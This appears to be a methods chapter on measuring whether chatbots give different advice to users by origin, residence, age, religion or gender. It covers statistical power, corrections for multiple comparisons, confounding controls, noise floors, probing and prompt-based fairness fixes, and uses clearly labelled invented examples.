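The most direct way to separate origin from residence is to vary each while holding the other fixed. With two countries, this takes four users, one for each combination of birthplace and residence. All four introduce themselves in the same form, such as "I was born in Nigeria and live in Germany", and give the same age, education and job.

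The researcher needs questions whose answer shouldn't depend on either country. A question about a twisted ankle that still hurts after three days works better than "I have a fever. Should I see a doctor?", because malaria is common in Nigeria and the right advice about a fever may differ there. The table shows invented figures for the share of responses that advise seeing a doctor.

| | Lives in Germany | Lives in Nigeria |
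|---|---|---|
| Born in Germany | 60% | 52% |
| Born in Nigeria | 58% | 42% |

Among people living in Germany, being born in Nigeria lowers the figure by 2 percentage points. Among people living in Nigeria, it lowers it by 10. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

(42 − 52) − (58 − 60) = −8 percentage points

In this example, origin hardly matters for someone living in Germany but matters a good deal for someone living in Nigeria. A test that compared only "I'm from Nigeria" with "I'm from Germany" would probably find close to the full 18-point gap between 42% and 60%, without showing that residence accounts for much of it.

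An interaction can also come from what the model assumes about an unusual combination of origin and residence. It may answer a German in Nigeria as if they were a well-paid engineer with private health insurance. Stating that all four users can easily afford to see a doctor would help rule this out. Similarly, if every user in a salary question is applying for the same job in Munich, pay levels in Nigeria don't justify different answers.

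The same four users should also ask questions whose answer depends on residence. Suppose each says they are opening a small shop where they live and asks for the standard rate of value-added tax, or VAT. It is 19% in Germany and 7.5% in Nigeria, and the United States has no VAT. For the user born in Nigeria and living in Germany, the possible answers mean different things:

| Answer | Judgement |
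|---|---|
| 19% | Correct |
| 19%, with an unrequested comparison to Nigeria | Correct, but influenced by origin |
| 7.5% | Wrong, because the model followed the user's origin |
| An explanation of American sales tax | Wrong, because the model assumed the United States |
| A different rate, presented as the German one | Wrong, because the model doesn't know the local rule |

A fifth user might mention only that they were born in Nigeria. The model should then ask where the shop is or state which country its answer covers. The test questions must have different answers in the two countries, because otherwise a correct response wouldn't show which country's rules the model applied.

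### Why continents are too large

Nigeria and Germany can't stand for Africa and Europe. Researchers often group countries by continent because they have too few participants from each one, but differences within a continent can cancel out. The results for highly educated users in the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues show how. These are Claude 3 Opus's scores on TruthfulQA:

| Group | Correct answers | Difference from no biography (percentage points) |
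|---|---|---|
| Iran | 74.1% | −4.1 |
| China | 81.6% | +3.4 |
| Both combined as "Asia" | 77.8% | −0.3 |

The model did worse for users from one Asian country, and better for users from the other, than for users with no biography. A researcher who reported only the average for Asia would miss this difference and conclude that the model treated Asian users almost exactly like users with no biography. Some of the difference may come from how the biographies were written.

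The result for a continent also depends on which countries are in the sample, as with PRISM's "Asia" group. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that answers to questions in Spanish favoured Mexico and Argentina and neglected Honduras and Bolivia, so a Latin American group could look well or badly served depending on which countries its members came from.

Researchers who use statements or memory notes can add countries with little extra work. For example, crossing four countries of birth (Nigeria, Kenya, Iran and China) with two countries of residence (Germany and the United Kingdom) gives eight users. If the results for Nigeria and Kenya are similar, researchers can reasonably report them together, but only as a result for those two countries.

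## Comparing the axes on equal terms

A sensitivity score counts the questions on which a model's answers differ significantly between groups. It depends partly on how sensitive the model is to the trait being tested, but also on how many people are in each group, how many groups the researcher compares, and what else the groups differ in. A model's answers could therefore differ significantly between Christian and non-religious users on 60% of questions, and between women and men on 40%, even if the model is no more sensitive to religion than to gender.

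### Group size

The chance that a test finds a real difference is called its power. For a comparison of two groups at the 5% level, it is roughly:

power ≈ Φ(d ÷ √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) − 1.96)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. d is the true difference, measured in standard deviations. One standard deviation is roughly how far a typical user's result lies from the average.

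These examples use illustrative group sizes and a true difference of 0.3. With 700 and 650 people, the square root is 0.054 and the power is Φ(5.51 − 1.96), or over 99.9%. With 700 and 20 people, the square root is 0.227 and the power is Φ(1.32 − 1.96), or 26%. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, but the second test misses the difference about three times in four. Adding people to the larger group hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would raise the power only to 27%.

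PRISM's real groups cover nearly this whole range. The table's last column gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a test would find 80% of the time.

| Comparison in PRISM | People | Chance of finding a difference of 0.3 | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with men | 718 and 757 | Over 99% | 0.15 |
| Non-binary people with men | 21 and 757 | 27% | 0.62 |
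| Christians with people of no affiliation | 487 and 851 | Over 99% | 0.16 |
| Jews with people of no affiliation | 42 and 851 | 48% | 0.44 |
| Muslims with people of no affiliation | 31 and 851 | 37% | 0.51 |
| Ages 65 and over with 18–24 | 106 and 297 | 76% | 0.32 |
| Born in Africa with born in Europe | 118 and 605 | 85% | 0.28 |
| Living in Asia with living in Europe | 79 and 610 | 71% | 0.33 |

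These figures are approximate because each person counts as one result and the 104 people who filled in the survey but never chatted are included. The 851 people with no affiliation are the 762 non-religious participants plus those who called themselves agnostic or spiritual.

Group size directly affects the sensitivity score. If a model's answers to women and to non-binary users both differed from its answers to men by 0.2 standard deviations on every question, the expected score would be 97% for women and 15% for non-binary users. The scores of 10–20% that Kearney and colleagues found for non-binary users therefore don't show that the models respond less to a user being non-binary than to a user being a woman.

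*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of how to check medical risk models, found the same problem across 15 patient characteristics. The number of significant results for a characteristic correlated more strongly with the gap divided by its minimum detectable effect (0.78) than with the size of the gap itself (0.56). The patients were synthetic, so the result is about the statistics, not any real group.

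Small groups make religion look less influential, if anything, so they can't explain why it stood out in the Oxford study. But because the groups are small, we can conclude little from a low score for Muslim users. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's check of its own software for approving medical treatment, treats any comparison with less than 80% power as inconclusive. This is a good rule for testing chatbots too.

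Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant, a point *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes about rare combinations of traits. If a model answers no to half of all users, all four people in a group will get a no by chance about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so even this most extreme result is not significant at the 5% level. In an experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected the same planted gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and 95% when it had 120.

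Researchers can plan around this. A formula from Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, gives the total number of people needed for 80% power:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁²/p + σ₂²/(1 − p)) ÷ (τ − t)²

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups, p is the share of people in the first group, τ is the gap the researcher expects, and t is the largest gap they would tolerate. With standard deviations of 1, an even split, an expected gap of 0.3 and a tolerated gap of zero, n is about 350. So 350 people in two equal groups give a far better test than 720 people split 700 to 20. To show that the gap is above 0.1, rather than just above zero, the researcher needs about 785 people.

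A researcher can compare two axes fairly in PRISM by using the same group sizes for both. To compare gender with age, they could draw 106 women and 297 men at random, calculate the score, and repeat this many times. A new dataset would need about 98 Muslim users, three times as many as PRISM has, to detect a difference of 0.3 with 80% power. Group size is mostly not a problem in tests that use stated cues.

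### Number of groups

At the 5% level, a single comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the groups don't really differ. Age has five bands to compare with the youngest. If the five comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

The true figure is somewhat lower because all five comparisons share a reference group.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is a common remedy. The researcher puts the p-values in order, from smallest to largest, and gives each its own limit, which is 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. They then find the last p-value that is within its limit and accept that result and all those above it. Here is an invented example for age:

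| Age band compared with 18–24 | p-value | Limit | Significant before correction | Significant after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and over | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 55–64 | 0.018 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 45–54 | 0.035 | 0.03 | Yes | No |
| 35–44 | 0.045 | 0.04 | Yes | No |
| 25–34 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No | No |

This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to at most 5%. The stricter Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. It would apply a threshold of 0.01 to every test here and accept only the first result.

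Kearney and colleagues describe no correction for multiple testing of their sensitivity scores. Neplenbroek and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg method across models, subjects and characteristics. They also used analysis of variance, which checks all the groups on an axis at once and gives a single p-value, so age gets no more chances of a false positive than gender. After correction, 108 of their 240 tests were significant, compared with about 12 expected before correction if there were no real differences.

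Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a study's conclusion. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage in which only the applicant's name varied. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. To check that their method could find bias, they also planted differences of known size, and the measured differences tracked those sizes, which makes the finding of no difference much more informative. However, the study tests bias toward the applicant described in the request rather than the user.

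False alarms alone are unlikely to explain the Oxford scores of 50% or more, because chance would produce an average score of only about 5%. But an individual score can be much higher than that by luck, because the same conversations come before every question, so the results for different questions aren't independent. For example, if PRISM's 31 Muslim participants happened to talk about job searches unusually often, a model might recommend lower salaries to them on dozens of questions, and all of those questions would count as sensitive.

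A permutation test can measure how much chance contributes to a sensitivity score. The researcher shuffles the religion labels among the participants, keeping each person's conversations together, and recalculates the score. Repeating this a thousand times shows what scores arise by chance. If one shuffle in ten produces a score of 40% for a group of 31 people, a real score of 40% for Muslims isn't remarkable. The same score might be very unusual for a group as large as PRISM's women.

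### Overlap between axes

A model can seem to respond to religion when it is responding to something else that differs between religious groups, such as age. In an invented example, a model advises 50% of younger users and 44% of older users to see a doctor, whatever their religion. Younger users make up 60% of the non-religious group and 30% of the Christian group.

- Non-religious users: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 44% = 47.6%
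- Christian users: 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 44% = 45.8%

The gap of 1.8 percentage points comes entirely from age. Controlling for age in a regression would reduce it to zero, but controlling only for conversation type would leave it looking like an effect of religion.

The Oxford regression for religion was of this second kind, and the regressions for region left out ethnicity. Kearney and colleagues say they usually control for age, gender and ethnicity, but drop a control if it has an established real-world link with the characteristic they are testing. Most Black participants in PRISM come from Africa, so separating ethnicity from birthplace would be difficult, and the researchers say they were not interested in doing so.

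This choice is reasonable for some purposes. If the question is whether users from Africa and users in Europe get different answers, it doesn't matter whether the difference comes from birthplace or ethnicity, because the users get the same answers either way. But the choice rules out concluding that region matters more than ethnicity, or that the two are separate findings. The missing controls for religion also rule out concluding that religion itself matters.

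Adding more controls wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Separating the effect of birthplace from that of ethnicity requires participants who break the pattern, such as Black participants born outside Africa. If a dataset has 100 Black participants born in Africa and 10 born elsewhere, the minimum detectable difference between the two groups is 0.93 standard deviations, so the test could easily miss anything but a large difference.

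Kirk and colleagues warn that PRISM is too small to test many combinations of traits. When they tried to make their UK and US samples match the census more closely, they had no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to include. A regression can still estimate a result for such a group, but only by assuming that the effects of age, gender and ethnicity add together without interacting.

To rank the axes fairly, the researcher should apply the same controls to each and report every gap with and without them. The other traits probably explain a gap that nearly disappears when the controls are added, and probably don't explain one that barely changes. If the controls make a gap's margin of error very wide, the data can't separate the effects of the traits, and the researcher should say so.

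### A common measure of size

A common measure of how much answers differ is the standardised gap:

standardised gap = (group average − reference group's average) ÷ standard deviation between users

If a model recommends $300 less to one group on average, and recommendations vary between users with a standard deviation of $1,500, the standardised gap is −0.2. The same calculation works for yes/no questions if the researcher first takes the share of yes answers for each user. A salary gap for religion and a medical gap for age are then both measured in standard deviations. The gaps in dollars and percentage points still belong in the report because they are easier to interpret.

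Neplenbroek and colleagues report enough detail to estimate the gaps on this scale. With Gemma 3, the salary recommendations for two users from different groups who talked about different topics differed by $1,681 on average. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of about $1,490. The average significant salary gap of $360 between the most distinct groups would then be about 0.24 standard deviations. This figure is rough because the $360 is an average over three models and two datasets rather than Gemma 3 alone. The gender gaps were on the order of $100, or about 0.07 standard deviations.

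A more direct comparison takes pairs of users and asks how much a shared group reduces the difference between them. These are the average differences in Gemma's salary recommendations:

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Two people of the same religion, age band or gender who talked about the same topic got salary recommendations almost $1,500 apart. Belonging to different groups added only $3 to $14 to that gap. In the most extreme cases, recommendations from individual conversations differed by $20,000.

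The figures in this table are averages over all the axes, so one axis could matter more than the rest. They also understate consistent gaps. If one group's average is $360 lower but both groups vary widely, the gap barely changes the typical difference between two people's figures, because in many pairs the person from the lower group still gets the higher figure. The table is therefore a good guide to why two individuals' figures differ, but a poor way to decide whether a group is at a disadvantage.

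The gap between the two groups furthest apart has a different weakness. It tends to be larger for axes with small groups. Suppose participants' average salary recommendations have a standard deviation of $1,000. By chance alone, the average for 757 men will typically be about $36 from its true value (1,000/√757), and the average for 31 Muslims about $180 (1,000/√31). A small group can therefore easily come out highest or lowest by luck. This may be part of the reason religion and region, which have smaller groups, had larger gaps than gender in this study.

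One way to measure a whole axis is by the share of variation between users that it explains. If two groups of equal size have averages 0.3 standard deviations apart, that share is only about 2%. It is less affected by chance results in small groups, but it can hide a large gap that affects few people. If a model treated 31 Muslims in a sample of 1,500 people very badly, religion would still explain little of the variation. A report should therefore include both the share for each axis and the standardised gap for each group.

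### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor can be much higher for some decisions than for others. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test in which a clinical AI agent changed its decision in 8.7% of repeat runs. The rate ranged from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for caution with controlled drugs. The paper also cites accuracy differences of up to 15% between runs of models that were set to give the same answer every time. Researchers should therefore measure the noise floor even when they have turned off a model's randomness.

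Counting how often the answer flips when the user's group changes, as some researchers do, is a poor way to look for bias. *Instability Floors* (2026) shows that for a yes/no decision, a real difference between groups adds only the square of that difference to the flip rate. For example, if a model says yes to one group 55% of the time and to another 45% of the time, the difference raises the flip rate by only one percentage point.

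- Two runs for the same user disagree 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5% of the time, whichever group the user is in.
- One run for each group disagree 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 50.5% of the time.

A gap of 10 percentage points between two groups raises the flip rate by just one point (0.10² = 0.01), so a researcher who looked only at flips could dismiss a serious bias as noise. Comparing the groups' averages directly, 55% with 45%, shows the difference much more clearly. If the researcher doesn't subtract the floor, the flip rate overstates bias, because even an unbiased model would appear to change its answer half the time.

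The noise floor also depends on the model and its settings, so a floor measured on another model or at another level of randomness can't replace rerunning unchanged prompts in the same test.

### When a small gap matters

Neplenbroek and colleagues call the group differences minimal, but they argue that such differences affect the advice people get and are hard to detect. They say the application determines whether the differences are a cause for concern.

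Small gaps are worrying partly because so many people use chatbots. The average significant gap for benefits questions was 2.5 percentage points. Among a million users in the less favoured group, that would mean 25,000 more people being told they don't qualify, and some of them might never apply.

Small gaps can also add up for one person. If a starting salary is $360 a year lower and the gap grows by 3% a year, the person loses about $27,000 over 40 years. This assumes that the employer pays whatever the model recommends and that the person never makes up the difference, so the real loss would usually be much smaller.

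An average can also hide larger losses. Models often recommend round figures, so an average gap of $360 is unlikely to mean that everyone in the group gets $360 less. It could mean that one person in 14 gets $5,000 less and the rest lose nothing.

However, scale can make any gap look serious. With enough users, a difference of 0.01 percentage points affects thousands of people, so the number affected isn't enough to decide which gaps deserve attention. If an unrelated chat can change a salary recommendation by thousands of dollars, making answers more consistent would help far more people than closing a $360 gap between groups, and it might also close part of that gap.

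Direction also matters, and a small gap is most worrying if it goes the same way across models and kinds of question, because the same people then lose out repeatedly. The salary gaps for age weren't consistent, since older users did worse in the Oxford study but younger users did worse in its reproduction. The harm a wrong answer could do matters as well. Advising one group to seek care for a possible emergency one percentage point less often is worse than recommending them a salary $100 lower, even if the salary gap is larger when standardised.

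Before seeing the results, researchers should decide how large a gap they would tolerate. Otherwise, they may be tempted to call a gap "small but important" or "significant but negligible" depending on what they hoped to find.

### What to report

A report that compares axes should include:

1. The number of people, conversations and prompts in every group, including the reference group.
2. Every gap in ordinary units with a 95% confidence interval, whether or not it is significant.
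3. The standardised gap, and the standard deviation behind it.
4. The minimum detectable effect for each comparison.
5. The noise floor, measured on the same model with the same settings.
6. The number of comparisons, which of them the researcher planned in advance, and how they corrected for the number.
7. Each gap with and without a set of controls that is the same for every axis.
8. The largest gap the researcher would tolerate, and why.
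9. Separate results for each kind of cue.

This example uses invented figures for medical advice after real chats. A gap is the difference, in percentage points, in how often the model advises users to see a doctor. The researcher has decided in advance to tolerate a gap of up to 2 points in either direction. The standard deviation between users is 10 points, and rerunning the same prompts changes the averages by less than 0.2 points.

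| Comparison | People | Gap (95% interval) | Standardised gap | Minimum detectable gap | Gap with controls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with men | 700 and 700 | −0.4 (−1.4 to 0.6) | −0.04 | 1.5 | −0.3 (−1.4 to 0.8) |
| Ages 65 and over with 35–44 | 400 and 400 | −3.6 (−5.0 to −2.2) | −0.36 | 2.0 | −3.5 (−4.9 to −2.1) |
| Christian with non-religious | 500 and 800 | 1.3 (0.2 to 2.4) | 0.13 | 1.6 | 0.2 (−1.1 to 1.5) |
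| Muslim with non-religious | 30 and 800 | −3.0 (−6.6 to 0.6) | −0.30 | 5.2 | −2.8 (−6.7 to 1.1) |
| Born in Africa with born in Europe | 120 and 600 | 2.4 (0.4 to 4.4) | 0.24 | 2.8 | 0.9 (−3.0 to 4.8) |

The whole interval for the gap between women and men lies within 2 points of zero. The researcher can therefore say that any gap is smaller than the one they would tolerate, a stronger claim than "no significant difference".

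The model is less likely to advise older users to see a doctor, and the whole interval for the gap is beyond the tolerated 2 points. Controlling for gender, ethnicity, religion and region hardly changes the gap, so these probably don't explain it, but differences in what older people write about still might.

The gap between Christian and non-religious users is significant, even after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for five comparisons, but it almost disappears with the controls. It probably comes from age or another trait that differs between the two groups.

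The estimated gap for Muslim users is more than twice as large as the one for Christians, but it isn't statistically significant. With only 30 people, the true gap could be anywhere from nearly 7 points less advice to see a doctor to slightly more. The comparison is inconclusive, so it doesn't show that there is no bias.

For users born in Africa, the gap without controls is significant and may be larger than 2 points. With controls, the interval is twice as wide, because birthplace and ethnicity go together for all but a few participants in this example. The researcher can report that these users get different advice but not that birthplace is the reason.

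To claim that the model is more sensitive to religion than to gender, the researcher has to compare the two gaps. Ignoring direction, the gap for Muslim users is 2.6 points larger than the gap for women, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1.2 to 6.4, so the claim is unproven. The gap for older users is 3.2 points larger than the gap for women, with an interval from about 1.5 to 4.9, so in this example the data support the claim that age matters more than gender.

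## Finding the cause and checking a fix

If a test shows that a chatbot is less likely to advise older users to see a doctor, and the gap is well above the noise floor, the model may have inferred from the chats which users are older and treated them differently. Or it may have reacted only to what older people talk about or how they write. These explanations call for different fixes and predict different results.

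| Explanation | What it predicts | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model infers the user's group | The model can tell the groups apart, and its answers follow its own guess about the user | Have the model guess each user's age, then see whether the answers follow the guess |
| The model reacts to the topic | Older and younger users who discuss the same topic get similar answers | Keep the user's stated age and swap a chat about job searches for one about pets |
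| The model reacts to the style | The answer changes when only the wording of the chat changes | Rewrite the chat in simpler English with the same content |

More than one explanation can be true. A model could infer a user's age from the topic, which would make the first two explanations hard to separate.

### Whether models can tell who is writing

A model can treat users differently because of their age only if it can tell older users from younger ones. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether a model can infer such traits by having Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, read PRISM chats and choose the user's age band, religion and five other traits from lists. Kimi answered for 7,481 of the 8,011 chats and refused the rest, most of which were about controversial subjects.

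| Trait | Kimi's correct guesses | Score for always naming the commonest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4% | 58.9% |
| Gender | 58.6% | 49.8% |
| Religion | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| Marital status | 58.3% | 59.3% |
| Age | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Ethnicity | 68.4% | 73.2% |
| Education | 33.0% | 59.7% |

Kimi beat the simple strategy only when guessing gender and English proficiency. It guessed the most common groups too often, and it never guessed that a user was 55 or over.

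This is good evidence that a single chat reveals little about a user's age or religion, but it has gaps. Kimi didn't give any of the advice in the study, and the researchers had turned off its step-by-step reasoning. They also didn't ask it to guess users' regions, although the evidence of an effect is best for region.

A trait may also affect a model's answers even if the model can't name it. To test this, the researchers trained linear probes on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, two of the models that gave advice. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a trait from the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a chat. When the probes had to distinguish two groups of equal size, such as Christian and non-religious users or users from Europe and the Americas, the best scored about 0.7, where guessing would give about 0.5 and 1 is perfect. When they had to distinguish all the groups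 on an axis, the best scored about 0.4. The models' internal activity therefore contains a little information about who is writing.

Even a high probe score wouldn't prove that a model has formed a picture of its user, because the words of a chat can reveal the trait by themselves. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined probes from Chen and colleagues (2024) that had predicted users' ages from Llama 2's internal activity with 98% accuracy. Garg's classifier, which used only the frequencies of words and short strings of letters, also reached 98%. For gender, the probe scored 94% and the word-based classifier 92%.

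Two language models wrote the chats in that study while playing users with particular traits, so the wording contained many clues to those traits. When Garg trained the word-based classifier on one model's chats and tested it on the other's, its accuracy for age fell to 88%. The classifier had partly learned how one model plays an old or a young person.

Llama 2 may still represent its user's traits, but Garg's result shows that the probes can't establish that it does. A tester who uses probes should train a word-based classifier on the same chats and count only the probe's advantage over it. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared their probes with guessing but not with such a classifier, so even their modest scores may overstate what the models infer.

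### Stronger cues, stronger inferences

Models do seem to infer a user's traits when a chat is full of stereotypes. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 conversations from templates in which a user asks for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations mention neutral items such as bread, while others mention items that people associate with a group, such as miso soup for Asian users.

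A probe on Gemma 2 classed the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations when the items were stereotypically Asian, and in 7.4% when they were neutral. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The age probes were less trustworthy, because in neutral conversations they drifted towards classing the user as a child on both models.

When asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian items asked for a story about attending a festival from their culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Kimi's poor guesses therefore don't rule out that a model's answers depend on an inference it doesn't report.

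Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users said about themselves. When users stated their gender but talked about interests associated with another gender, the probe on Llama assigned them the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

In these conversations, every message after the greeting contains a stereotype, but real users rarely write this way. That is probably the main reason the inferences were so much stronger than in PRISM. The study included age but not religion or region.

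### The model's guess and the reading level

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depend on its guess about the user. They gave each model the same prompts as in their main experiment and had it classify the user as Black, White or unknown. When a note stated that the user was Black, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 classified the user as Black 99% of the time. When the prompt instead contained a real chat by a Black user, all three models did so less than 2% of the time.

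The researchers then fitted a regression for each of the nine combinations of model and subject. In simplified form:

answer = question + race the model guessed + race the cue signalled + reading level

The user's race as guessed by the model was a significant predictor in seven of the nine, and in those it had a larger effect than the race the cue was meant to signal. For example, GPT-5.2 recommended salaries about $1,240 higher when it guessed the user was Black rather than White. This supports the inference explanation for names and explicit notes. That explanation can't explain much about real chats, because the models almost never guessed from them that a user was Black.

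Reading level was significant in all nine combinations. A formula measured it in American school grades, giving text with longer sentences and words a higher grade. Each extra grade lowered GPT-5.2's salary recommendation by $254, so a difference of five grades changed the recommendation about as much as the guessed race did.

Some of this may reflect whether the prompt contains a chat at all, rather than readability itself. The kind of cue explained 45% of the variation in reading level, because adding a real chat raised the level and African American English lowered it. Tonneau and colleagues also note that their regressions explained little of the variation in answers.

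OLMo 2 provides better evidence that wording can matter by itself. It never guessed that a user was Black from African American English, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of either other model. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) similarly found that changes in the style of clinical texts affected models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'.

### The topic analysis step by step

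Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared many possible causes at once. For each conversation, they recorded the user's traits, the topic and a long list of language features, including politeness, emotions, sentence length and readability. They measured the language features separately for the user's messages and the chatbot's. For PRISM, they used the dataset's 22 topics, and for the Community Alignment Dataset, they treated each of the 560 ready-made opening messages as a topic.

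They then used these features to predict the model's average answer after each conversation, for example its average salary recommendation over 50 questions. Because there were so many features, they used ElasticNet, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise:

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ₁Σ|β| + λ₂Σβ²

Here y is the model's actual average answer and ŷ is the predicted one. The first term measures how far off the predictions are. The other two penalize every coefficient according to its size, so a feature that adds little to the prediction ends up with a coefficient at or near zero. The researchers fitted 30 of these regressions, one for each combination of three models, two datasets and five subjects, and always tested them on people whose chats were not used for fitting.

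Topic was generally the best predictor. In the Community Alignment Dataset, the regression explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations. Chats about luxury travel raised the recommendation, and chats about tight budgets or job searches lowered it. In PRISM, where the topics are much broader, topic's advantage over the other predictors was smaller and sometimes absent. For Qwen3.6's political answers, topic had no weight.

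It is uncertain how much larger the effect of topic is than that of language features, because the published coefficients for the two don't seem to be on the same scale. The researchers say they standardised every feature, which would make each coefficient the effect of a change of one standard deviation. But no opening message accounts for more than 233 of the 26,521 chats. With topics this rare, the largest standardised topic coefficient for benefits questions (nearly 19 points) would mean that one topic changed the share of yes answers by about 200 percentage points, which is impossible.

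Comparing pairs of users avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on coefficients. In all five subjects, all three models gave more similar answers to two users who had discussed the same topic.

However, in Gemma's salary recommendations, sharing a topic reduced the average difference only from about $1,680 to $1,500, and sharing a group hardly reduced it. Most of the remaining $1,500 must come from something else in the chats. Narrower topics might account for some of it, since two people can both talk about "managing relationships" and have little else in common.

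Finally, the researchers tested whether topic explains the influence of the users' traits. They ran the regressions with and without topic and calculated how much the coefficients for age, gender and other traits changed. The median change, averaged over the 30 regressions, was a drop of 14%.

That average combines drops of about 7% in PRISM and about 21% in the Community Alignment Dataset. PRISM is the better test, because its participants chose what to talk about. In the other dataset, most people received their opening message at random, so topics shouldn't differ systematically between groups. The larger drop there may come from how ElasticNet shrinks weak predictors when strong ones are available.

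Topic is the best predictor known so far of differences between two individuals' answers. But in PRISM, accounting for topic removed only a small part of the influence of users' traits. Neplenbroek and colleagues call topic the "primary driver of demographic bias", which goes further than these results support.

### How topic can still disadvantage a group

These are some of the topics that can act as proxies, and their effects on the models' advice:

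| Topic | Who discusses it more in PRISM | Effect on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Job search | Younger users | Lower salaries, but more often told they qualify for benefits |
| Immigration policy | Users in Europe and the Americas | More conservative political answers; less often told they qualify for benefits |
| Managing relationships | Users in Africa | Less often advised to see a doctor |
| Abortion | Users in the Americas | More often advised to see a doctor; better legal answers from Gemma, worse from Qwen |

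The size of the resulting gap between groups is easy to estimate:

gap = effect of the topic × difference in how often the groups discuss it

Suppose having had a chat about job searches lowers the recommended salary by $1,500, and 20% of younger users but 5% of older users have had such a chat. The average recommendation would then be $225 lower for younger users than for older users ($1,500 × 0.15), which is similar in size to the gaps researchers have found with real chats.

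The younger users in this example get worse advice for no good reason. The salary question already states the job and the user's experience, and an earlier request for help finding work doesn't change either. As with the insurer and the red cars, a test that changes only the stated trait would miss the problem. Older users who look for work also get worse advice, so correcting how the chatbot responds to that topic would help them too.

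The evidence that chat topics explain the gaps between groups doesn't rule out that the model is inferring a user's group. If a model takes a chat about pets as a sign that the user is European, a regression that controls for topic will hide the effect of that inference. The gaps are also small, so even a weak inference could produce them.

Similar answers don't prove that a model makes no assumptions about its users. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) tested how much expertise models internally attributed to users. These estimates varied more across demographic groups than the reading levels of the answers did, and the paper concludes that testing behaviour alone underestimates such associations.

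### Instructions to be fair

The easiest fix is an instruction in the system prompt. Neplenbroek and colleagues instructed Llama and Qwen to reflect on biases that could arise from users' stated or inferred characteristics, and added: "Ensure your advice is fair and not biased toward or against any group." They repeated the PRISM test in three subjects.

| Subject | Significant differences before | After | Average gap before | After |
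|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions | 13 | 1 | 0.73 points | 0.60 points |
| Benefits | 10 | 10 | 2.17 points | 2.47 points |
| Salary | 12 | 12 | $337 | $339 |

The instruction helped only with political questions. The average gap shrank by less than a fifth, so the drop from 13 to 1 overstates the improvement. The topic explanation predicts roughly this result. If a model reacts to job searches and not to age, an instruction to avoid bias against groups shouldn't change its answers. But models can also fail to follow such an instruction, so the result doesn't settle the cause.

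The wording came from *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026), which tested three instructions on job and news recommendations. Each prompt listed ten jobs a person had applied for or ten news stories they had read, and the model recommended five more. The prompt referred to the person as "this user", by a pronoun such as "her", or by a role that suggests an age, such as "a senior citizen".

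For each group, the researchers measured how much the recommendations overlapped with those for "this user", then calculated how much this overlap varied between groups. The table gives the results for jobs. A lower figure means the model treated the groups more evenly.

| Trait and model | No instruction | "You are an unbiased system" | General instruction | Instruction that names the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
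| Age, Gemma 2 | 0.242 | 0.156 | 0.200 | 0.151 |
| Age, Llama 3.1 | 0.208 | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| Age, Mistral | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.114 | 0.119 |
| Gender, Gemma 2 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.071 | 0.080 |
| Gender, Llama 3.1 | 0.034 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Gender, Mistral | 0.047 | 0.073 | 0.053 | 0.033 |

(The second heading paraphrases the instruction.) The largest improvement was 74%, for age with Llama. For gender, every instruction made Gemma about three times as uneven.

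The age results are also hard to interpret, because a college student and a senior citizen may reasonably want different jobs. A low figure can be misleading. In the news test, the age figures were close to zero because every group's recommendations had almost nothing in common with the neutral ones.

Some models over-corrected when the instruction named gender. If the prompt said "her", they recommended more news about women's sports and achievements, while their recommendations for "him" and "them" stayed largely the same. A user who had shown no interest in such stories would get them only because of a pronoun, which is the kind of tailoring the instruction was supposed to prevent.

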